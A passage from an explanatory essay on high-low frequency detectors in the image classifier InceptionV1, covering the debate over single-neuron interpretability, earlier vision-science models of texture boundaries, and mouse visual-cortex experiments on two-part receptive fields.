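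The essay also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata argues that the cat and car images both contain a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. High-low frequency detectors could have caused the same confusion, because a microphone, a hummingbird's head and a watermark seem unrelated if spatial frequency is not considered.

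But an imaginative observer can find something in common among almost any set of pictures, so such explanations need a separate test. The explanation of high-low frequency detectors passed one in the experiments with synthetic patterns. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they know all of it.

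Much of the new evidence comes from language models. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its range, and Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main role. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a related model increased its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some were polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely using neurons as using autoencoder features.

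In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

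Together, these studies weaken the case for assuming that single neurons are too mixed to interpret. They are less informative about convolutional layers like mixed3a, where the OpenAI researchers had already found many neurons easy to interpret. In such layers, the disagreement is mostly about details. A supporter of superposition could take the general and fur-specific boundary features in mixed3b 376 as two features sharing a neuron. Cammarata might instead see the preference for fur as an extension of the neuron's main function, since the essay argues that neurons often take on related functions during training.

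Whether a network represents a feature in one neuron or across several affects how researchers should search for it. A matching neuron is stronger evidence than a matching direction because a layer has many more directions than neurons to choose from. But a search limited to single neurons would miss the feature in any network where it is spread over several.

Even if Cammarata is right, correlating single neurons would not be enough. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks cover broader concepts. In a small network, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network has a neuron for each kind. If high-low frequency detectors follow the same pattern, a small network might have a few that each respond to a wide range of angles, while a large one has many that each respond to a narrow range. Neurons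 from the two networks would then correlate imperfectly, even though each was easy to interpret. Those retrained networks would be good for testing a linear map between families of detectors, because they differ in size but learned from the same photographs.

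## Earlier vision science: had the feature been anticipated?

The OpenAI researchers did not expect high-low frequency detectors, but vision scientists might have. Long before InceptionV1, vision scientists were studying how animals and people find boundaries with no change in brightness. Their models already contained most of the detector's parts, arranged slightly differently.

### Boundaries without a change in brightness

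An ordinary light–dark edge is a first-order boundary. A second-order boundary separates regions that differ in contrast, texture orientation or spatial frequency but not in average brightness. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, a brain-imaging study, explains second-order stimuli, in which a property like contrast varies across space in a way that a brightness filter cannot detect. Its example is a pattern of fine stripes whose contrast slowly rises and falls, so that bands of bold stripes alternate with bands of faint ones. A filter as wide as a band cannot find where one band ends, because the light and dark stripes add up to the same total everywhere. A filter as narrow as a stripe responds to single stripes and carries no direct signal about the bands.

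The usual explanation of how people see second-order boundaries is the filter–rectify–filter model. As *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* describes it, the model has two stages of linear filtering with a rectifying step between them, and the filters in the second stage have larger receptive fields. A simple version first applies a fine filter F to the image I at every position x, which gives an output u(x). It then removes the sign, and finally compares two regions with a coarse, oriented filter G:

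u(x) = (F ∗ I)(x)

R = max(0, Σ G(x) · |u(x)|)

Here ∗ means sliding the filter across the image, and G is positive on one side of the receptive field and negative on the other. Taking the absolute value stops the light and dark stripes from cancelling. The result is large in the bold bands and small in the faint ones, so G detects the boundary between them.

Filters tuned to particular spatial frequencies were already a standard idea in the 1980s. Graham (2011) recalls that a model with many "analyzers", each sensitive to a limited range of spatial frequencies, positions and other properties, seemed at the time to explain very well how people detect faint patterns.

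### The model and the detector compared

With the notation of the weight analysis, in which H and L are the activities of the high- and low-frequency groups and S is the spatial factor, a high-low frequency detector computes approximately

R = max(0, Σ S(x) · (H(x) − L(x)))

| Step | Filter–rectify–filter model | High-low frequency detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fine filter | F | Striped Gabor filters in the first layer |
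| Rectification | Absolute value | Negative values become zero |
| Signal to compare | One channel, \|u\| | An opposed pair, H − L |
| Coarse filter | G | Spatial factor S |

The two kinds of rectification are closely related. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (2020), Gabor filters in the first layer almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, and some neurons in the next layer add up both members of a pair. The sum is |u|, and the same arithmetic makes the boundary detectors in mixed3b insensitive to polarity. These next-layer neurons respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and the texture neurons in conv2d2 can take input from them.

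The main difference is that high-low frequency detectors use an opposed pair of channels, one for fine texture and one for coarse. A fine-texture channel alone cannot distinguish a change in frequency from a change in contrast, because both alter the amount of fine texture. Subtracting the coarse channel helps separate the two, as can be seen in an example with invented numbers.

| Toy image | Left H, L | Right H, L | Single channel (H only) | Opposed pair |
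|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Fine texture, fainter on the right | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Mixed texture, fainter on the right | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The opposed pair does not respond to the mixed texture, and it responds four times as strongly to the change in frequency as to the faded fine texture. For the single channel, that ratio is less than two. This selectivity would be useful in photographs, where mist or glare can fade part of a surface even where there is no boundary between objects.

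Vision scientists had also come close to this refinement. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* (DiMattina and Baker, 2019) mainly concerns changes of contrast, for which the simplest model needs only two second-stage filters, one for each of two possible stimuli. It also sketches an extension to natural boundaries where one object hides part of another and several cues differ between the two sides. The extended model would have more kinds of fine filter, and its second-stage filters would respond to different combinations of features. A high-low frequency detector is one such filter. The extended model would also let coarse brightness filters contribute directly to the decision, because natural boundaries contain both first- and second-order cues. The object boundary detectors in mixed3b combine cues in a similar way.

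### Neurons in cats and monkeys

Physiologists had looked for the biological counterpart of the model since at least the 1990s. An early report, *A cortical locus for the processing of contrast-defined contours* (Mareschal and Baker, 1998), studied the visual cortex of cats. Entezari and Bair, who found neurons for boundaries between sharp and blurred regions in AlexNet, highlight a finding from this line of research that the orientation of a cat neuron's inputs may be unrelated to the orientation of the boundary the neuron detects. InceptionV1's detectors are similar, because their preferred orientation comes from the layout of inputs that are mostly insensitive to orientation.

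Later studies extended the search to monkeys. Li, Yao and colleagues (2014), in *Form-Cue Invariant Second-Order Neuronal Responses to Contrast Modulation in Primate Area V2*, reported second-order responses in single neurons in V2, which receives much of the output of the primary visual cortex (V1). In *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2*, researchers fitted a two-layer model to recordings from three macaques viewing patches of natural greyscale images. For 34 per cent of the neurons, the second layer added activity from one part of the receptive field and subtracted activity from another. This arrangement can help detect borders between textures and resembles the two-sided spatial factor of a high-low frequency detector.

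Many of the cat and monkey neurons that fit the filter–rectify–filter model respond to ordinary brightness edges as well as second-order ones. This makes them more like the object boundary detectors in mixed3b than high-low frequency detectors.

The physiological evidence is also disputed. An imaging study of area 18 in cats found that contours with no change in average brightness produced patterns of activity with the same orientation preferences as ordinary contours. The researchers thought the stripes in their images were too fine for the area to respond to directly, so they proposed a filter–rectify–filter explanation. *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli* found similar responses in macaques, but a model based on the small, oriented receptive fields of ordinary V1 and V2 neurons predicted all of them. On that account,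 the imaging results do not require neurons that detect the contour as a whole. Entezari and Bair cite a major study concluding that macaque V2 probably has no direct role in encoding shapes that differ from their background only in texture.

For high-low frequency detectors, a more serious limitation is that this research relied heavily on changes in contrast. Such experiments test for neurons with the same general design, but not for neurons that compare fine texture with coarse. The idea of such a comparison was nevertheless familiar. Hallum and Movshon (2014), who studied how surrounding patterns affect neurons in V1 and V2, include spatial relationships of spatial frequency in their definition of second-order features, along with those of contrast and orientation.

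### Which side people see as the figure

Psychologists had tested frequency differences more directly. When people look at a picture, they usually see one region as the figure, an object with a shape, and another as the ground behind it. In some pictures, either region can be the figure, as in Edgar Rubin's drawing of a vase that can also look like two faces. In 1986, Victor Klymenko and Naomi Weisstein used such pictures to test whether spatial frequency influences which region people see as the figure.

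Weisstein (1988), in *The Interaction of Sensory & Perceptual Variables*, summarises the experiments. The researchers filled the regions of three ambiguous pictures (Rubin's picture, a Maltese cross and a simple two-part field) with stripes of different frequencies, from 0.5 to 8 cycles per degree of visual angle, doubling at each step. They then measured how much of the time an observer saw each region as the figure. Observers saw the higher-frequency region as the figure most of the time, and its advantage grew with the ratio between the frequencies. A pattern seen mostly as figure beside a coarser one could therefore be seen mostly as ground beside a finer one.

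Weisstein's group had predicted this result. In earlier experiments, observers detected sharp lines better when they saw a region as figure, and blurred lines better when they saw the same region as ground. The group proposed that seeing a figure involves slow analysis of fine detail, while seeing the ground involves fast processing of coarse structure. If so, fine detail should in turn make a region look like a figure.

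The higher-frequency region also appeared nearer. James Brown and Weisstein measured this effect by showing each eye a slightly different image, which created an opposite impression of depth, and adjusting the difference until the two impressions cancelled. Spatial frequency was only one of several influences, however. Observers sometimes saw the higher-frequency region as the background, and flicker may have been a stronger cue.

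Kingdom and Keeble (2000) reported in *Luminance spatial frequency differences facilitate the segmentation of superimposed textures* that frequency differences also help when textures lie on top of each other. That task has no dividing line for a high-low frequency detector to find, so the result supports the importance of spatial frequency in separating surfaces but isn't evidence for any particular kind of neuron. The figure–ground experiments have the same limitation to a lesser degree. They show that a comparison between neighbouring regions affects what people see, but many different circuits could make that comparison.

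The experiments do suggest a use for polarity. To decide which side is the figure, a visual system has to detect which side is finer, and the boundary detectors in mixed3b mostly discard that information. A unit in the fifth layer of AlexNet seems to keep it. Entezari and Bair found that this unit preferred a blurred background surrounded by sharp forms, and that a sharp object surrounded by blur suppressed it. They suggest that neurons for blurred boundaries could help a network locate the object it has to classify, as well as find its outline.

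### Why spatial frequency changes at boundaries

One reason for the connection between frequency and boundaries is focus. When a lens focuses at distance s, it spreads each point at another distance d over an angle of approximately

β = A · |1/s − 1/d|

where A is the width of the aperture and β is in radians. Suppose a photographer focuses a 400 mm lens with an aperture of 71 mm on a bird 10 metres away, with a hedge at 15 metres. Then β is about 0.0024 radians. On a standard full-frame camera, the picture covers about 0.086 radians from side to side. If a program shrinks it to the 224 pixels that InceptionV1 takes, each point of the hedge covers about six pixels. Leaf detail that repeats every four pixels would almost disappear, while the bird's feathers would stay sharp.

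Eyes produce this blur too, despite their smaller apertures. When an eye with a 4 mm pupil focuses at one metre, a distant background blurs by about 0.23 degrees, nearly twice the width of a full cycle of the finest stripes in the figure–ground experiments. Entezari and Bair cite experiments in which people used blur to judge depth.

Their AlexNet results also suggest how blur occurs in ImageNet. For the three second-layer units with the clearest preference for blur, they examined the ten patches that excited each unit most. Of these 30 patches, 29 were out-of-focus parts of photographs that had a sharp object elsewhere. The sample is small and consists only of extreme cases. To measure how useful the cue is, researchers would have to compare the spatial frequencies on the two sides of many hand-drawn object outlines, and do the same for randomly placed lines.

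Blur has other causes, including shadows, smooth shading, motion, and light scattering in air or water. Some of these create a change of frequency within a single object. Two surfaces in focus can also differ in texture, as with gravel beside a painted wall, and either the nearer or the farther one can have the finer texture. The same grass looks twice as fine from twice as far away, so perspective tends to put fine texture in the background, while focus on a nearby object puts it in the foreground. The depth effect in Brown and Weisstein's experiment agrees with focus and not with perspective. Because the two conflict, a change of frequency gives a classifier better evidence that a boundary exists than of which side is nearer. This may be why the boundary detectors in mixed3b accept both polarities.

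### Models that learned from unlabelled photographs

If changes of frequency are common in natural images, a model might discover them just by learning the statistics of those images, without having to recognise objects. Yan Karklin and Michael Lewicki built such a model more than a decade before InceptionV1. They introduced it in *A Model for Learning Variance Components of Natural Images* and developed it further in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Learning Nonlinear Statistical Regularities* (2005).

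The model describes each patch of 20 by 20 pixels as a sum of 400 basic patterns, most of them small edges or stripes. The amounts of these patterns vary together in ways that depend on the image. In a patch of bark, for example, all the patterns that match the grain tend to be strong, though each may be positive or negative. A second layer describes these shared changes in strength:

log(λᵢ / c) = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ vⱼ

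Here λᵢ is the typical strength of basic pattern i in the current patch, c is a constant, vⱼ is the activity of second-layer unit j, and Bᵢⱼ is that unit's effect on pattern i. Training adjusts B to make a set of natural images as probable as possible under the model. Like rectification, the model treats strong positive and strong negative amounts of a pattern alike.

Karklin and Lewicki first trained 30 second-layer units on patches from ten photographs. The most common type of unit recorded where the contrast lay, for example in the top or bottom half of the patch. They attributed this to the many patches that contain a small object against a fairly uniform background. Other units contrasted fine with coarse patterns over the whole patch, or one orientation with another. As a control, they trained the model on artificial data in which the basic patterns varied independently, and it learned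 almost nothing. With the 2005 version, which had 100 units, they moved a window across a photograph. The second-layer activities changed more slowly than the amounts of the basic patterns and followed properties such as overall contrast or the dominant spatial frequencies.

These units are related to high-low frequency detectors, but most of them encode position or frequency rather than a difference in frequency between positions. Combining a position unit with a frequency unit cannot represent that difference either. Let p be +1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, and let s be +1 for fine patterns and −1 for coarse ones. The combination adds an effect of p to an effect of s, whereas a high-low frequency detector must respond to their product.

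| Basic patterns | Two units together, p + s | One combined unit, p × s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, top half | 2 | 1 |
| Coarse, top half | 0 | −1 |
| Fine, bottom half | 0 | −1 |
| Coarse, bottom half | −2 | 1 |

In the sum, fine patterns exceed coarse ones by 2 in both halves, so the same frequency dominates everywhere and only the overall contrast changes. In the product, fine patterns dominate the top half and coarse ones the bottom. The detectors in InceptionV1 have the product form, S · (H − L).

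Karklin and Lewicki mention that the organisation of some units was not obvious, so a few units of the product type may have gone unnoticed. According to the published descriptions, the model learned where texture lies and how fine it is from natural images alone. A single unit encoding both would be a small extension, but there is no clear evidence that the model learned one.

### Who was surprised

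The OpenAI researchers were not looking for any particular feature when they found the detectors. Their survey of early vision grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* has 17 references, none about second-order vision. Its discussion of whether the feature is really so unnatural mentions that photographers have a name, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background, but not that vision scientists had a model for detecting texture boundaries. The researchers may have known of this work without citing it, but the filter–rectify–filter model is so close to their circuit that they would have had good reason to cite it.

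Researchers with a background in visual physiology interpreted much the same discovery differently. Entezari and Bair posted their AlexNet results in December 2019, less than three months before *Zoom In* appeared. They found neurons that respond where blur begins while looking for neurons that prefer blur, which had been reported in the macaque area V4. They connected the boundary neurons with research on second-order vision and compared them to double-opponent cells in the macaque cortex, which contrast colours between neighbouring places as the boundary neurons contrast textures. They predicted that similar neurons could exist in the visual cortex, where nobody had yet characterised them well. Six years later, Ding and colleagues reported a parallel in mice.

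The people who found high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 were not looking for them, but similar ideas had been proposed before. Vision scientists already knew the general mechanism well, along with the influence of spatial frequency on figure and ground. The specific combination, an opposed pair of fine and coarse channels in one oriented neuron, is harder to find in the earlier work. Nobody seems to have predicted before 2019 that an image classifier would learn a family of such neurons from photographs.

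## Evidence from recordings in mouse visual cortex

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* ended with a guess that frequency detection might be common in natural vision too, and Entezari and Bair had predicted something similar. This is hard to test in an animal because researchers have limited time with each neuron and cannot show it millions of pictures. Ding and colleagues trained a network to imitate a mouse's neurons, used it to find images that should excite them, and showed those images to the same mouse. Many of the neurons, all in the primary visual cortex (V1), had a receptive field with two parts. One part usually responds to a fine texture even if the texture shifts, and the other responds to a particular, usually coarser pattern in a particular place. The experiments on live mice confirm these two parts much more directly than a preference for boundaries.

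### From the mouse to a model and back

Ding and colleagues call their method an inception loop, though it does not involve InceptionV1. On the first day, an awake, head-fixed mouse on a treadmill watched 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. The researchers used a microscope to record thousands of excitatory neurons at once in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. These neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when they fire. The mouse saw 5,000 of the photographs once and the other 100 ten times. The repeats let the researchers separate a neuron's consistent response from random variation.

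Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. All the neurons share its three convolutional layers, and each neuron has its own weights for combining the outputs at one place in the image. Other parts of the network correct for eye movements, running speed and pupil size. The researchers measured its accuracy on the 100 repeated photographs, which they had kept out of training, with a normalised correlation:

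CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

Here CC_abs is the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's average responses, and CC_max estimates the highest correlation that any model could reach given the noise. The median was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, comparable to that of the best models of mouse V1. Since 0.71² is about 0.5, the model accounts for roughly half of the explainable variation in a typical neuron's responses. Its predictions could still be badly wrong for images unlike those it was trained on.

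The researchers then used the model to generate two kinds of image for each neuron. The first is the most exciting image, which they found much as feature visualization does for an artificial neuron. The second is a set of 20 varied images that should all excite the neuron strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. The program adjusts them to minimise

L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0, 0.85 − rᵢ/r*) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

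where rᵢ is the predicted response to varied image Iᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the difference between two images, pixel by pixel, within the receptive field. The first term penalises any image that falls below 85 per cent of the best response. The second pushes the two most similar images apart, and λ sets its weight.

This measure treats two shifted copies of a pattern as different, whereas the diversity term that Schubert and colleagues used on InceptionV1 ignores position. The method is therefore good at revealing tolerance of shifts, which the tests on InceptionV1's neuron 136 could easily have missed.

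On the second day, the researchers found the same neurons again and showed the mouse the images. They gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast, close to those of the training photographs. This made the images less likely to drive a neuron far outside its usual range, as optimised images can in InceptionV1. The images were still unusual. Of the 41 million crops of natural photographs the researchers ran through the model, only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent threshold.

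### How the mice responded

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked about 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting image, slightly less than the 85 per cent the model had predicted. The images also excited their target neurons more than they excited other neurons.

To test whether the varied images worked merely because they resembled the most exciting one, the researchers changed the most exciting image in random directions and also searched for similar natural photographs. Both sets were closer to the most exciting image than any of the varied images were, yet they evoked only 55 and 63 per cent of the varied images' response, respectively. The neurons therefore tolerate certain changes to an image but not others.

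The researchers tested whether the varied images looked the same to mice, which have poor eyesight. They trained a classifier to use the activity of all the recorded neurons to identify which of two varied images a mouse had just seen. Its median accuracy was 80 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Activity across the visual cortex therefore differed between the images, even though both excited the same neuron.

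The neurons differed in the changes they tolerated. For some, all 20 images were nearly identical, as expected for a simple cell. A small group responded to the same stripes in shifted positions, like complex cells. Others, which Ding and colleagues call texture cells, responded to almost any crop of a particular texture. In many neurons, one part of the receptive field responded to different crops of a texture, while another part required a fixed pattern. These bipartite cells do not form a sharply separate class, because the neurons' tolerance for variation ranged continuously from the level of simulated simple cells to that of complex cells.

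### Testing the two parts

Describing a set of images by eye is unreliable, so Ding and colleagues turned the description into a recipe for new images:

image = m_V · T + m_F · M

Here M is the most exciting image and T is a random crop from a texture optimised for the neuron. The mask m_V selects the part of the receptive field that varies, and m_F selects the part that stays fixed. To choose the masks, the researchers started with the pixels that differed most among the varied images, enlarged the region step by step, and kept the size that best combined strong responses with variety.

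For comparison, they made images from one texture covering the whole receptive field. In the mice, the two-part images evoked 86 per cent of the response that the varied images did, and the uniform textures evoked 31 per cent. If the two samples of neurons are comparable, these figures correspond to roughly 65 and 23 per cent of the response to the most exciting image.

The two-part images had an advantage because they contained a piece of the most exciting image, and if the fixed part were large enough, they would hardly differ from that image. But the responses remained strong when the researchers excluded neurons whose images consisted mostly of the fixed part. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports two fairer comparisons, both in the model. Blending a texture with the most exciting image over the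 whole receptive field produced 88 per cent of the two-part images' activation and 75 per cent of their variety. Using separate textures for both parts produced only 69 per cent of the activation. The first comparison shows a modest advantage for the spatial division, and the second is better evidence that one part requires a fixed pattern.

The researchers also showed the mice the most exciting image with each part removed in turn. Neurons kept 74 per cent of their response without the fixed part but only 33 per cent without the texture part. When the researchers filled the fixed part of the two-part images with random pieces of photographs, 55 per cent of the response remained. Unsuitable content may therefore reduce the response more than no content does, as in a high-low frequency detector, where fine texture on the wrong side inhibits the response. The comparison is only suggestive,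 because the percentages have different baselines and the random pieces could have been unsuitable in many ways besides their frequency.

The two-part division could have been produced by an error, for example if the microscope mixed light from two neighbouring neurons, each responsible for one part. To check this, the researchers used electrodes to record 364 neurons in layer 2/3 of six mice and found a similar degree of two-part structure. It was no greater in neurons whose recordings showed more signs of contamination. The check was not fully independent of the imaging, because the model of the electrode data fitted better when it reused the shared layers of a model of the imaging data.

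Eye movements could also make a neuron seem to tolerate shifts, but models trained only on trials in which the eyes stayed nearly still gave similar results. Finally, the two parts might have been the neuron's centre, which is its main receptive field, and its surround, where stimulation modifies the response. The researchers mapped the centres with small light and dark dots and found no consistent relation to either part.

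In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers selected neurons with relatively high tolerance. In the other five, they chose at random from all neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well, which made up about 79 per cent of those available. The results were similar in both groups, so they are not limited to a few specially chosen cells.

### Frequency and boundaries in the model

A neuron with this two-part structure resembles a high-low frequency detector only if the two parts prefer different frequencies. For 1,200 randomly selected neurons from six mice, Ding and colleagues compared the two-part images with versions in which more of the texture replaced the fixed pattern. The change raised the image's median frequency for about 77 per cent of neurons, meaning the texture was finer than the pattern, and lowered it for about 5 per cent. Simulated simple and complex cells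 showed almost no such difference.

Next, they put 10,000 pieces of bird photographs into one part of the receptive field at a time, leaving the other unchanged. Finer detail in the fixed part went with a weaker predicted response in 79 per cent of neurons, and finer detail in the texture part went with a stronger one in 65 per cent. But the median correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09, so frequency explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the first case and less than 1 per cent in the second. Many other properties of the images evidently affect the response too.

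To test whether the division follows the edges of objects, the researchers used 11,788 photographs of birds with hand-labelled outlines. From more than a million crops, they used the model to select the 100 that most excited each neuron. For 51 per cent of neurons, the texture part matched the bird and the fixed part matched the background better in these crops than in random ones, while for 5 per cent the match was worse.

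Birds in photographs differ from their backgrounds in many ways, so the researchers then replaced both bird and background with stripes but kept the outlines. They made equal numbers of four kinds of image and used the model to identify the crop that each neuron responded to most strongly.

| Favourite image | Mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| The same stripes everywhere | 0.9% |
| Boundary of frequency only | 39.2% |
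| Boundary of orientation only | 21.6% |
| Boundary of both | 38.3% |

In all, 99.1 per cent of mouse neurons preferred an image with a boundary, compared with 75 per cent expected by chance, since three of the four kinds of image contain one. Most simulated cells, including 83 per cent of simple cells and 75 per cent of complex cells, preferred the same stripes throughout the image. Among mouse neurons, 77.5 per cent preferred an image with a frequency difference and 59.9 per cent preferred one with an orientation difference, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance for each. These figures cover only each neuron's single best image, so a neuron in the "frequency only" row might respond almost as strongly to an orientation boundary.

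The texture part tended to coincide with the finer stripes whether they filled the bird or the background. In this respect the mouse neurons resemble InceptionV1's detectors, which respond to frequency rather than objects.

Ding and colleagues ran all of these boundary tests only in the model. In the University of Göttingen's press release, Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says that the predicted best images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings support this for the most exciting and varied images. They do not establish that 99.1 per cent of real neurons prefer a boundary between two sets of stripes, because nobody showed the mice the striped birds.

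### How similar are the mouse cells and the network detectors?

| Property | InceptionV1 detectors | Mouse bipartite cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture on one side | All fifteen | Most neurons, according to the model |
| Preferred orientations | Cover the full circle | No comparable survey |
| Coarse side | Coarse texture, at almost any angle | A fixed pattern |
| Frequency boundary without a natural object | Excites them | Excites them in the model |
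| Inputs | Opposed groups for fine and coarse texture | Unknown |
| Use | Helps later neurons find object boundaries | Unknown |

The mouse cells match the network detectors most closely in their arrangement of frequencies. Most of the cells prefer finer detail in one part of the receptive field than in the other, and the finer part has a definite location, which is a form of polarity. But a two-part receptive field need not have a straight dividing line, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether the cells form a family of rotated copies, as the InceptionV1 detectors do.

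The clearest difference between the mouse cells and InceptionV1's detectors is that the mouse cells require a fixed pattern on the coarse side. In InceptionV1, the inputs for that side respond to coarse texture in general, so one would expect the detectors to accept different coarse textures there. The mouse cells resemble a texture cell joined to a simple cell more than a detector that compares two textures.

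This mismatch could be smaller than it looks, because the difference in frequency could itself produce the apparent difference in tolerance. Suppose a neuron tolerates shifts of up to 3 degrees of visual angle everywhere in its receptive field. If one side prefers stripes that repeat every 6 degrees, a shift of 3 degrees either way covers every possible position of the stripes, so that side will seem to respond to any crop. If the other side prefers stripes that repeat every 40 degrees, the same shift moves them by less than a tenth of a cycle, so that side will seem to require a fixed pattern.

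The simulated cells could not show this effect, because each one preferred a single frequency. A researcher could look for it by running the same procedure on simulated neurons that have two preferred frequencies and the same tolerance throughout. Generating varied images for InceptionV1's fifteen detectors would be just as useful. If the detectors also showed one variable and one fixed part, they would resemble the mouse cells much more closely. If both parts varied, the two kinds of neuron would probably have different functions.

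Even the finest stripes in the bird images, which repeated every 5.8 degrees, were coarser than the coarsest stripes in the human figure–ground experiments, which repeated every 2 degrees. Focus can hardly produce frequency changes at this scale for a mouse. If its pupil were 2 mm wide and its eye focused on something 10 cm away, a distant background would blur by only about 1.1 degrees, too little to erase a texture that repeats every 5.8 degrees. Differences between surfaces, such as leaves and bare soil, are a more likely source of these frequency changes in a mouse's surroundings. If mice and image classifiers have converged on the same feature, they may have done so for partly different reasons.

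### The missing account of the wiring

The case for recurrence in artificial networks is stronger because the detectors in several of them are built from similar parts. For mice, Ding and colleagues used MICrONS to examine whether tolerance increases from one neuron to the next. This dataset combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse with a map of connections from electron microscopy.

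Restricting the data to well-measured excitatory neurons in layer 2/3 left 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving neurons, with 706 connected pairs. The control pairs had branches that pass close to each other but form no connection. Each neuron's diversity index is about 0 for simple cells and 1 for complex cells. On average, the receiving neuron's index was higher than the sending neuron's by 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in control pairs. Less tolerant neurons also formed more connections relative to the distance over which they had the opportunity to connect.

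This fits the old idea that neurons build tolerance by combining less tolerant inputs, but the evidence is weak. The comparison of 0.16 with 0.14 gave P = 0.04, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The preprint reported the same averages with P below 0.0001. The 706 connections came from only 19 sending neurons, and the researchers found no difference in average tolerance between the receiving neurons and the controls.

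The analysis also concerns tolerance in general, not the two-part structure or its frequencies, so it does not show whether one group of inputs responds to fine texture and another to coarse patterns, or where each group connects. It includes only excitatory neurons, so it leaves out inhibition, which InceptionV1's detectors depend on. Ding and colleagues expect a more complete map to let them study how several inputs together produce a bipartite cell.

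### How independent is the evidence?

The model of the mouse neurons is a convolutional network that learned from ImageNet photographs, as InceptionV1 did. Shared training data might explain why two networks have the same feature, but the photographs cannot explain why the mouse neurons have two parts. The mice already had a working visual cortex before the experiment, and nobody trained them to recognise the ImageNet categories. A real match in a mouse would therefore be stronger evidence of convergence than another match in a network trained on ImageNet.

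The photographs and the convolutional design could still have distorted the measurements. For example, a network that easily represents a contrast between two textures might wrongly predict that neurons respond to one. To test their procedure, Ding and colleagues simulated the responses of 60 simple cells and 60 complex cells to 5,000 photographs and added noise. They then trained the same kind of network on these responses and generated images in the same way. The images showed the expected striped patches, which kept their position for simple cells and shifted for complex cells.

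The procedure therefore does not make every neuron look bipartite. But simple and complex cells are an easy test, because a convolutional network learns striped filters easily. Simulated neurons with more irregular receptive fields would have been a harder test.

The researchers also changed the network's starting weights, its architecture and the method for generating images. The new images for a neuron still resembled its original ones much more than those for other neurons. In three further mice, they trained a model on responses to films and used its predictions for the ImageNet photographs to train a second network. That network's measure of two-part structure had a correlation of 0.66 with the measure from the usual method. When the researchers showed the mice this network's images, the varied ones evoked 80 per cent of the response to the most exciting ones. The main result therefore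 does not depend on recording responses to the photographs.

The experiments on live mice are the best check for errors in the model, but only for the claims they test. Researchers could test the match with high-low frequency detectors by showing live mice the same two-sided synthetic patterns as artificial networks and scoring the biological and artificial neurons in the same way.

### From a universal representation to a possible parallel

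In *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022) presented the discovery at a conference as a form of tolerance confined to part of the receptive field, so they apparently did not start from the network feature. The comparison with artificial networks became prominent later. In the abstract of their April 2025 preprint, Ding and colleagues suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", and in the discussion they noted a "striking resemblance" to high-low frequency detectors.

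The abstract of the published paper does not mention artificial networks' features or universal representations. In the discussion, Ding and colleagues still write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the detectors, but they conclude only that it "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision. The more cautious wording suits the evidence better, because the pattern was fixed and the wiring is unexplained.

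The researchers also propose that the cells help mice separate objects from backgrounds. Andreas Tolias, who led the work at Stanford, says in the University of Göttingen's press release that differences in texture or frequency are "precisely the kinds of signals needed" for this. This is plausible because earlier experiments showed that mice can use texture to find a figure, though those experiments mostly used differences in orientation or in the position of stripes. Nobody has yet shown that a mouse relies on these cells, or on changes of frequency, to find an object.

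It is also uncertain whether the finding applies to primates, whose vision is closer to human vision. Mouse neurons had already shown signs of irregular receptive fields. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste, 2016) found that a neuron's selectivity for orientation changes with the spatial frequency of the stripes shown. They proposed that receptive fields in layer 2/3 are asymmetric, and that this could help mice encode natural scenes.

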